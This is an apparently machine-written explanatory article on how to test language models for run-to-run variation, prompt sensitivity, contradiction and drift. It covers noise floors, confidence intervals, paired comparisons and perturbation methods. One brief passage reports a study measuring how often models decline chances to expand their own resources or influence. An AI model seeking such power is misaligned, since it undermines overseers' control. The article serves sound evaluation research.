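# Testing language models for instability, contradiction and drift

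## Instability, contradiction and drift: what each term means

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One way to evaluate it is to ask it the same thing more than once and compare the answers. The tester may repeat the question word for word, reword it, ask its opposite, or ask it again months later. Unlike grading a single answer, comparing answers doesn't require an answer key, so the method also works on questions to which nobody knows the right answer.

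Most language models give varying answers even when nothing has changed. A tester who rewords a question and gets a different reply cannot tell from those two replies whether the rewording affected the answer. Instability, contradiction and drift are therefore easiest to define using some basic probability.

### A prompt and its distribution of answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer ends. For a prompt *x* (the text the model receives) and an answer made of tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

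P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model with fixed settings has a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and each reply is one draw from it. Researchers often work with the log probability, the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token, because adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A token with probability 0.7 has a log probability of about −0.36. If a provider discloses log probabilities, a tester can read part of the distribution directly. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate it by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears.

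Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Lowering *T* widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. A 70/30 split between two tokens at temperature 1 becomes roughly 84/16 at 0.5. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so repeated runs should give the same output, but they sometimes differ. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, attributes the remaining variation to hardware and implementation.

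The distribution depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the temperature, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider or business places ahead of the user's text), so set-ups that share a model name can have different distributions. A served model is a model as users reach it through a provider, including its weights, hardware, software and system prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) similarly uses "arm" to mean a model together with everything about how it is run, including whether its step-by-step reasoning is on or off.

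Last, a test needs a scorer, which is the rule, person or second model that sorts answers into categories or grades them. The scorer determines which differences between replies count, since two replies can differ in every word and still agree in substance.

### One question, five askings

The question "Did Shakespeare ever visit Italy? Answer yes or no." has no answer key, because no surviving document settles it. Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.7.

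| How the tester asks | What stays the same | What changes | What a difference may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice in the same words | Prompt, model, settings | Nothing | Run-to-run variation |
| In other words | Meaning, model, settings | Wording | Sensitivity |
| In the negative | Subject, model, settings | The question becomes its opposite | Contradiction, if the answers clash |
| After twenty turns of conversation | Question, model, settings | The preceding text | Drift within a conversation |
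| Three months later | Question, name of the model | The date, and whatever the provider altered | Drift in calendar time |

Run-to-run variation means differences between an unchanged model's answers to the same prompt. If a yes/no question gets one answer with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, two independent runs disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that analyse customer feedback, applies the requirement that nothing change between runs strictly, keeping the prompt, the documents, the provider's configuration and the path through the system fixed.

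A perturbation is a deliberate change to a prompt or its surroundings, made to see whether the output changes. One kind is a meaning-preserving variant, a reworded or reformatted prompt that should get the same answer as the original, such as "Did Shakespeare travel to Italy at any point in his life?" If the probability of a yes drops from 0.7 to 0.4 under the new wording, the model shows sensitivity, meaning that the perturbation has changed the distribution of answers beyond run-to-run variation. The tester has to ask each version many times to detect this, because single answers to the two wordings would disagree 54% of the time, against 42% for two answers to the original wording. Instability covers both run-to-run variation and sensitivity.

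A model can answer consistently when a prompt is repeated but differently when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models choose genes from a fixed table of measurements, with one prompt stressing statistical significance and another the size of the effect. The models' choices shifted between the two prompts, even where repeating each prompt gave highly stable lists. The paper acknowledges that the prompts ask for slightly different things, so part of the shift may be a proper response to a different instruction. Testers have to judge whether a variant preserves the prompt's meaning before they can interpret the result.

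The negative form, "Is it true that Shakespeare never visited Italy?", should get the opposite answer to the original question. Matching answers, such as yes to both, form a contradiction, which means two or more answers from one model that cannot all be true. Whether answers contradict each other is a matter of logic, but a contradiction can still arise by chance. Suppose a model says yes to the original with probability 0.7 and yes to the negative with probability 0.3. These probabilities are consistent, yet independently drawn answers will contradict each other 42% of the time. Scoring is also error-prone. "No" should mean that he did visit Italy, but "No, he never did" means that he didn't, so a scorer that reads only the first word can record a contradiction that isn't there.

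Different answers do not always contradict each other. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person's birthplace, where two different cities are contradictory but a city and its country are not.

Drift is a change in the distribution of answers to the same prompts between an earlier and a later point, either within a conversation or over calendar time. When a question is repeated after twenty turns, its wording is the same, but the model's input now includes the twenty earlier exchanges. One could fairly call those exchanges a perturbation, but "drift" is the better word when studying how answers change as a conversation grows. When answers change over a few months, the user usually cannot see the cause. The provider may have replaced the model's weights, edited the system prompt or moved the model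 to other hardware without changing its name.

### Noise that looks like drift

The share of yeses can fall by chance, without drift. Suppose the tester asks the Shakespeare question twenty times in January and gets fifteen yeses (75%), then asks it twenty times in April and gets twelve (60%). If the probability of a yes was 0.7 throughout, two such batches would differ by three or more yeses more than a third of the time.

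Kaplan measured the same effect on real models. A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. Kaplan put 180 questions to each of 40 set-ups twice to find out how often a model declines chances to expand its own resources or influence. The two samples from one set-up typically differed by about 3 percentage points. If the samples had been collected months apart, that difference could easily have been mistaken for a change in the model. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as many as chance predicts. The difference measured when nothing has changed is called the noise floor, and a result must exceed it to support a claim of drift or sensitivity.

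Many evaluations run each prompt only once, so they cannot measure how much a model's output varies between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10 to 34% of the variance in output arose within a model, and warned that single samples can make sampling noise look like an effect of the prompt or the model.

### The same words in other hands

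The literature has not settled on these meanings. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for variation in outputs when the same prompt is run repeatedly, and reserves "behavioural drift" for progressive change over time. A reader who sees a figure for "drift" therefore needs to know whether any time passed between the measurements. Kaplan defines drift as the difference in the rate of acceptable answers between a model after further training and a reference version of it. This is reasonably close to the ordinary sense, though the tester changes the model deliberately and the measure does not depend on elapsed time.

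"Consistency" is even less clearly defined. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey of work since 2019, found no agreed definition and sorted the existing ones into logical kinds, which follow the rules of formal logic, and non-logical kinds. "Self-consistency" can mean a technique for better reasoning, in which the model works through a problem several times and the most common answer is selected. In research on explanations, it can mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for how often a model applies a concept the same way when it generates something and when it later evaluates it.

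Software can separate the tests even where the terms for them overlap. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, has one mode that sends an identical prompt three to twenty times, another that steps the temperature from 0 to 2, and a third that adds "please", changes the punctuation or rephrases the prompt. The third mode ranks each variant by how many words its output shares with the original output. That figure reflects both sensitivity to prompt changes and run-to-run variation, so a user would want to compare it with the repeats from the first mode.

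### From software testing to language models

The idea of checking answers against each other is older than language models. Software testers usually rely on a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, but many programs have no practical oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking whether a program's outputs for related inputs fit together as they should. Their clearest example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But the distance from *y* to *x* must equal the distance from *x* to *y*, and if the route passes through *v*, the distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must add up to the total. Chen and colleagues show a program with one wrong line that returns a plausible distance of 34. Running the program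 again on the reversed route and on the two parts of the route exposes the fault. Similarly, when a program solves a system of equations, swapping two of the equations must not change the solution.

Testers now call such a rule a metamorphic relation. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, it has the form

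Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ ("*x₂* paraphrases *x₁*"), the outputs of the program *f* must stand in relation Rₒ ("the two outputs are equal"). If they don't, something is wrong, but the test can't identify which output is at fault. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the program is correct, because it can make the same mistake twice.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the approach to language software with a method called CheckList. Two of its three kinds of test come from metamorphic testing and need no labelled answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, swapping place names in tweets to airlines should not change whether a tweet is classified as positive or negative, but Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these tests. A directional test makes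 a change that should shift the output in a known direction. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should never make a tweet's rating more positive, but the same service failed 34.6% of these tests. These results date from 2019 and are mainly of historical interest.

A year later Elazar and colleagues applied the idea to factual knowledge. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, a model should complete "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on" with the same network. They measured consistency as the share of pattern pairs on which the model gave the same answer, using only relations with a single right answer per subject. BERT-large, a leading model of the period, gave the same answer on 61.1% of pairs and was correct on 48.1% of the facts. Consistency was higher, at 65.2%, for facts it got right with at least one pattern. Consistency alone does not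 show knowledge, since a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

In all this early work, a changed answer could be attributed to the change in the input, because the shortest-route program returns one output per input and Elazar and colleagues took only BERT's top-ranked word. That inference fails when a model samples its answers, since the same input can then produce different answers. Software testers had already met this problem. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) describes statistical metamorphic testing, which extends the method to non-deterministic programs such as health care simulations. The equivalent for a language model is to require that two distributions of answers match, instead of two individual outputs.

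Cho and colleagues catalogued 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, including "no transformation", which means asking the same question twice, as in the Shakespeare example, and negating a true-or-false question. They then ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three models, including a GPT-4 version from 2023, and found violations in 18% of the tests. When they repeated the 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times, only 28% failed every time, and 62% failed at least six times.

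Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems too optimistic, since well over a third of the recorded failures passed in at least half of the runs, and nobody repeated the tests that had passed the first time. Repeating a test also cannot correct for a faulty rewording. One attempt to add a harmless misspelling turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile". Of the violations that human reviewers traced to faulty rewordings of this sort, 46% failed all ten runs, compared with 21% of those they judged to be real errors by the model.

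## How much answers vary when nothing has changed

When Cho and colleagues repeated failed tests with the same prompts, most passed at least once in ten runs. Such variation can come from random token choice, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, differences between machines, or the scorer's mistakes. Repeating a prompt many times averages out only some of this noise, so it helps to know the source.

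### Where the variation comes from

At ordinary temperatures, most of the variation comes from sampling. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. If two runs had a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they would produce identical 200-token answers only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). One-word answers mostly avoid this build-up, unless the model reasons step by step first, because the final word then depends on all the sampled reasoning before it.

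A tester can sometimes fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Fixing the seed is therefore little use for comparing a model before and after a change.

Served models still give varying answers at temperature zero, where sampling can't be the cause. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 twice, for a total of 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to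 1,240. In the article's demonstration, a computer added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all tiny, although the correct total was always zero.

A language model's calculations consist largely of long sums, and the order of the additions can change between two identical requests because a provider processes many users' requests together in a batch. The software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so a prompt sent at a busy moment goes through a different sequence of additions from the same prompt sent at a quiet one. Users can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them. A common alternative explanation is that a graphics processor does many things at once and adds up the pieces in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines argues that this hardly ever happens when a language model generates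 text, and points out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same processor, gives the same result to the last digit.

To test this, Thinking Machines collected 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. There were 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then split over Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Rounding errors are so small that they can only change the output where the top two tokens have almost equal scores, but a long answer contains many such points. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused the variation, at least for this model and software.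 The fix slows the software down. A job on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one.

Hardware can also affect a model's answers. The same multiplication may give slightly different values on two types of processor, or under two versions of the software, even if each set-up always reproduces its own value. If a provider spreads requests over several kinds of machine, the answers therefore come from a mixture of slightly different distributions. Thinking Machines mentions this only in passing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yuan and colleagues that infrastructure alone can shift results by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. That figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical shift.

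Finally, the scorer makes errors. Suppose a model answers yes every time, but the scorer misreads 5% of the replies at random. Two runs will appear to disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Random misreadings also shrink real differences, because they pull every rate towards 50%. With the same scorer, a true gap between 90% and 70% would appear as 86% against 68%. When the scorer is itself a language model, it may also grade the same reply differently each time. A tester can measure this inconsistency separately by having it grade a fixed set of replies twice.

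### Measurements on repeated prompts

Nicholson measured how much the answers of two small models varied when the prompt stayed the same. The models were gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves over the internet, and llama3.1-8b, which ran on a local machine. The prompts asked for things like summaries, advice and haiku, and Nicholson ran each one 20 or 30 times on each model. The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, and the average word overlap between pairs of answers, where an overlap of 1 means that two answers use the same set of words.

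| Model | Temperature | Distinct answers per run | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

At temperature 0.7 nearly every answer was new, as expected with free text of any length. The figures at zero are harder to interpret. Nicholson takes 0.24 to mean that gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, but a count of distinct answers doesn't show how often outputs differ. Suppose 30 runs produce seven distinct answers, a ratio of 0.23. Two runs chosen at random disagree 37% of the time if 24 runs agree and the other six each differ, but 88% of the time if the seven answers are equally common. The ratio also depends on the number of runs, and it can't reach zero, since 30 identical answers still score 0.03. In the Feynman experiment, an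 extreme case, 1,000 runs produced 80 distinct answers, a ratio of only 0.08. But the most common answer appeared just 78 times, so two randomly chosen answers would differ at least 92% of the time.

The result for llama3.1-8b is odd because Nicholson ran it with fixed seeds and one request at a time, so neither sampling nor other users' requests should have affected it. The paper also cites earlier work in which models of this size were fully consistent at temperature zero. One possible cause is that software often stores its work on a prompt and reuses it, which Thinking Machines says can change the order of additions. Nicholson did not investigate the cause. The study has one author, tests two small models and counts any change of wording as a difference, so it is weak evidence about how often the substance of a model's answers changes.

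To separate changes in correctness from changes in wording, the tester has to compare scored answers. Kaplan found few published figures of this kind. The closest were in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which reported that an unchanged version disagreed with itself at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. These rates are much lower than those for disagreement in wording, as one would hope, since differently worded answers such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" can both be correct.

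### The noise floor

The 42% disagreement in the Shakespeare example follows from a general formula. If a model answers yes with probability *p* and no otherwise, two independent draws disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse. If the model answers yes 90% of the time, two draws disagree 18% of the time.

Now suppose the tester rewords the question and the probability of a yes becomes *q*. One answer from each version will disagree with probability

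between = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

The average disagreement between two answers to the same version is

within = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

between − within = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*p* − *q*)²

Suppose a model chooses the first of two possible answers with probability *p* = 0.9 when asked the original question and *q* = 0.7 when asked a reworded version. Its answers to the two versions will differ 34% of the time. Two answers to the same version will differ 18% of the time for the original and 42% for the rewording, an average of 30%. The difference between 34% and 30% is 4 points, or (*p* − *q*)². A tester who reports only the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer differs between the two versions, would suggest that rewording changed a third of the answers, when nearly all of that disagreement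 would have occurred without it.

Both the original and the reworded prompt need at least two runs per question, because one can be noisier than the other. Here, repeated runs disagree 18% of the time for the original and 42% for the rewording. Subtracting only the 18% from the 34% disagreement between the two prompts would leave 16 points, when the correct excess is 4. Subtracting only the 42% would give minus 8.

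The formula also shows that flip rates are insensitive to small shifts. If the probability of a yes falls by 10 points on every question, the excess is only 1 point, which is hard to detect on top of a floor of 20 or 30. Comparing the two yes rates is much more sensitive. But if the rewording raises the probability by 20 points on half the questions and lowers it by 20 on the other half, the overall yes rate stays the same while the excess in flips is 4 points, so it makes sense to report both. For questions with more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared changes in the answers' probabilities, which comes to (*p* − *q*)² when there are two.

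A tester can't work out the noise floor from the overall yes rate. A model that has a 0.9 probability of saying yes to each question has a floor of 18%, while a model that always says yes to nine tenths of the questions and always says no to the rest has the same yes rate but a floor of zero.

Using temperature zero, or taking the most common of many answers, reduces the variation seen when nothing has changed, but it distorts the comparison. A fall in the probability of a yes from 0.9 to 0.7 is hidden because yes is still the more likely answer, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 appears as a complete reversal. That reversal is a real change in behaviour for someone who uses the model at temperature zero, but it is a poor measure of how far the underlying distribution has moved.

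### Checking a test against an unchanged model

A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model, using the same scorer and calculations as a real comparison. Kaplan likens this to checking whether a laboratory scale gives the same reading twice for one object. About 5% of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference should exclude zero, as they did in Kaplan's comparisons. If many more do, the intervals are too narrow or something changed between the two samples.

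The two samples should be timed like those in the real comparison. If a tester collects both in the same quiet hour, the null test will miss any variation caused by changes in the provider's load or hardware over a day or a week.

Testers can estimate the size of the noise more reliably from how the answers to each question vary than from the spread of overall scores. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, with a coin flip for every answer. Noise estimates based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual questions. The overall scores provide only five numbers to work with, instead of 500 individual results.

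A null test can't measure how much the result depends on the tester's choice of questions, because both samples use the same ones. In Wang's formula for comparing a model with itself, the variance due to the choice of questions is zero, leaving twice the variance of the model's answers. For yes/no answers, this is 2*p*(1 − *p*) averaged over the questions, which is the noise floor.

### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

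A test with a few hundred questions usually stands in for a much larger set that the tester might have asked. In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, this becomes an explicit assumption: the questions are a random draw from an unlimited, unseen pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the questions asked and the score on the whole pool. For *n* independent questions scored 0 or 1 with an average of *p*, it is

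SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 1,000 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

Miller splits the score on each question into the average that the model would get over many attempts, *x*, and a random deviation on this attempt, with variance σ². The variance of the overall score is then

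[Var(*x*) + average σ²]/*n*

The first term, which Wang calls data noise, comes from the choice of questions, some of which are harder for the model than others. The second, prediction noise, comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Both models in the previous example have a total variance of 0.09 per question. This is all prediction noise for the model that is unsure about every question and all data noise for the one that is certain about all of them.

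Which of these matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude. If the tester wants to know whether a model has changed its answers to these 100 questions, only prediction noise matters. Wang compares this to a driving test with a published list of questions. If the tester wants to say that the model has become less truthful or more cautious in general, the choice of questions matters too. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers every time. The first gets 50 right and the second gets 52. There is no prediction noise, but the first model could easily score higher than the second on a different 100 questions.

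### Paired comparison

When a tester compares two versions of a model, or two wordings, it is better to take the difference question by question than to compare two averages. Hard questions tend to be hard for both versions, so some of the data noise cancels out. With answers scored right or wrong, if the versions' scores differ on a share *d* of the *n* questions and their averages differ by δ, the variance of the paired comparison is (*d* − δ²)/*n*. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra data, though the tester must keep the result for each question.

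Wang gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Either pairing the problems or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points, because pairing removes much of the noise from the questions and averaging much of the noise from the answers.

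Across a large collection of paired comparisons, Wang found that prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, was usually larger than data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. This suggests that many evaluations could detect much smaller differences by running each question several times. However, all the data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the same may not hold for questions about opinions or values.

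### Paraphrases are not independent questions

The formulas so far assume independent questions, but tests for instability contain many related ones. Kaplan's test of self-interest has 180 questions, which are 30 basic questions each worded six ways. A model that declines extra computing power in one wording will probably decline it in the others, so the six answers contain less information than answers to six unrelated questions would.

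Statisticians call such a group a cluster. To account for clustering, Miller adds a term to the variance for every pair of answers within a cluster. The term is positive when the two answers tend to be high or low together. If clusters have *m* members and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With six paraphrases per cluster and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.5, so 180 paraphrases give as much precision as about 51 independent questions. With a correlation of 1, they give as much as 30.

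The correction can be large. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was nearly twice as large as the simple one, and on RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger. To account for this when calculating confidence intervals, Kaplan treats the basic question as the unit and resamples all six of its paraphrases together.

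Repeated runs of one question also form a cluster. If a tester runs 100 questions ten times each, using *n* = 1,000 in the simple formula gives a standard error that is too small. The tester should instead average the ten scores for each question and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 77% after an update. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the test needs a standard error small enough for the 3-point fall to equal 2.8 of them. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 above that line for the observed one to clear it 80% of the time. Solving for the number of questions gives

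*n* = 2.8² × variance/0.03²

Without pairing, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337, and the test needs about 2,900 questions for each version. With pairing, if 10% of the answers differ, the variance is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991, and about 860 questions are enough. The number needed with pairing depends heavily on the percentage of answers that differ.

| Share of questions on which the two versions' scores differ | Questions needed |
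|---|---|
| 34% (what unrelated scores would give) | about 2,900 |
| 20% | about 1,730 |
| 10% | about 860 |
| 5% | about 430 |

The noise floor limits which of the lower rows in this table a test can use. If identical runs disagree on 18% of the questions both before and after the update, single runs of the two versions can't differ on only 10%. The tester needs more questions or more runs of each question.

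The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would usually detect. A paired test with 200 questions, where 10% of answers differ, can usually detect a shift of about 6 points. If such a test detects nothing, there could still have been a fall of 3 points.

### What more runs can and cannot fix

Running each question *K* times divides the prediction noise by *K* but doesn't change the data noise. In the earlier example of the update from 80% to 77%, if identical runs disagree on 8% of the questions and the two versions disagree on 10%, prediction noise accounts for 0.08 of the 0.0991 variance. The remaining 0.0191 is data noise, which arises because the update affected some questions more than others. With four runs per question, the test needs about 340 questions instead of 860. With an unlimited number of runs,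 it would still need about 170.

Repeating questions doesn't reduce the number of requests a test needs if good questions are plentiful. Running 340 questions four times takes 1,360 requests per version, while running 860 questions once takes 860. For the same number of requests, new questions always help at least as much as repeats, because a new question reduces both kinds of noise. But good questions take time to write and check, and a tester who never repeats a question can't measure the noise floor. A reasonable compromise is to ask as many questions as possible and repeat at least some of them.

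In Miller's example of a test with few questions (198) and typical assumptions about the noise, going from one run to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By his formula, more runs can't reduce it below about 6.6 points, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten. If the answer is a single token and the provider discloses log probabilities, the tester can remove the sampling noise without repeated runs by reading the probability of each answer directly. Some variation may remain, because the log probabilities of some served models, including GPT-4.1, also fluctuate between identical requests.

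Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise with less computation, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In one example, the model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. The prediction noise vanishes, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce it. Wang observed something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise was larger than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

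Enough runs will also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another is right 61% of the time, repeated sampling will eventually detect the difference. Wang therefore recommends a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

### Noise that stays when the prompt and scorer are fixed

Messing argues that the usual standard errors are too small even when the tester has done all of this correctly. Those standard errors measure the uncertainty for one wording of the instructions and one scorer, but most readers will assume the result holds for any sensible wording and scorer. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of wording and scorer, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as it appeared.

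More data makes confidence intervals based on a single prompt and scorer less likely to contain the true value. In a simulation by Messing, 95% intervals of this kind contained it 42% of the time in small tests and only 7% in large ones. As the number of questions grows, the interval narrows around the average for that particular prompt and scorer, which may differ from the average across all prompts and scorers. The simulation was partly illustrative, but the same pattern appeared in human preference data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Intervals based on one prompt and scorer were reasonable with 100 votes, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time.

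Intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same questions are narrower still. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks, publishes intervals of this kind, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing reanalysed the results to also account for the choice of tasks and the software through which the models worked, the intervals no longer separated any pair.

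The scorer can be the largest source of variation. Messing had three language models judge whether responses to 141 hazardous prompts were safe, using five versions of the judging instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats, which gave 50,760 judgements. Disagreement between the judges about particular items made up 44% of the variance, while the wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges agreed on most items and split over a small group of borderline refusals. The size of the judges' share depends on the statistical model, and a different one put it at 87%, but it was the largest share in both. Messing notes that the five wordings were very similar, so the study probably understates the effect of wording.

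Kaplan reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most of the noise comes from the model under test and that adding questions is more worthwhile than improving the judge. The two studies measure different things. Kaplan compares a model before and after a change using the same judge, so any fixed bias in the judge cancels out. Messing asks how much the result would move if someone else picked the judge, which matters more for an absolute claim, such as that 94% of a model's responses are safe. For detecting change, Kaplan's approach seems more relevant, provided the judge stays the same and treats both versions alike. The judge can treat them differently if an update alters the model's style and the judge prefers one style to the other. Messing's analysis doesn't cover this case, since it leaves out interactions between the judge and the model under test.

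## Rewording the prompt: how variants are made and what they show

After measuring how much a model's answers vary between identical runs, a tester can change the prompt and see whether they vary more. Most such tests use variants that keep the prompt's meaning. Published results range from almost no effect to a loss of more than 20 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from how the testers made their variants and scored the answers.

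### Kinds of perturbation

The table applies the common kinds of perturbation to the question "Did Shakespeare ever visit Italy? Answer yes or no."

| Kind | Example | How the meaning could change |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and padding | The same text in capitals, or with five quotation marks at each end | The question may look like quoted text |
| Typos | "Did Shakespaere ever vist Italy?" | A typo can damage a name, a number or a "not" |
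| Synonyms | "Did Shakespeare ever travel to Italy?" | A technical term can lose its technical sense |
| Changed syntax | "Was Italy ever visited by Shakespeare?" | The emphasis can shift |
| Paraphrase | "Did Shakespeare go to Italy at any point in his life?" | A condition can go missing |
| Order of answer options | "Answer no or yes." | It shouldn't |
| Tone and framing | "Please" at the end, or "Imagine you are a historian" at the start | The new situation may call for a different answer |

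Changing only the capitalization in a prompt can change a model's answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a multiple-choice question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. A model correctly chose dogs, but switched to chickens when the heading "Answers" was changed to "ANSWERS".

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, tested the effect of tone by adding a polite word ("please"), a random word ("banana") or an insult to the end of 900 short questions. Random words lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 59.1% to 45.9%. The strongest insults lowered accuracy slightly less, to 62.0% and 46.9%, so for these two models most of the effect seems to come from the word being out of place, not from rudeness. Polite words changed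 each model's accuracy by less than 2 points.

A tester can check whether the order of answer options affects a model's answers by rotating them so that the right answer appears in every position. A model that always picks the first of four options when it can't work out the answer will be right in one rotation out of four. The scorer has to compare the content of the chosen options and ignore their letters. If "Jupiter" moves from B to D and the model's choice moves with it, the answer hasn't changed.

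A change in framing is the hardest kind of rewording to treat as meaning-preserving. A person might reasonably answer a question differently when told it is hypothetical, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily unstable.

### How testers make the variants

Software can make simple changes to a prompt by following fixed rules. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used software to add typos, split and merge words, and insert extra spaces. Their standard setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more than most people make. They padded the text with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends. Such rules are easy to apply and repeat, but they work regardless of meaning, so the researchers had to stop the typos from altering equations.

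A tester can also keep the question fixed and vary the template, meaning the instructions and labels around it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 12 templates for multiple-choice tests. Some label the options with letters and others with numbers, and some ask for the answer in a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice.

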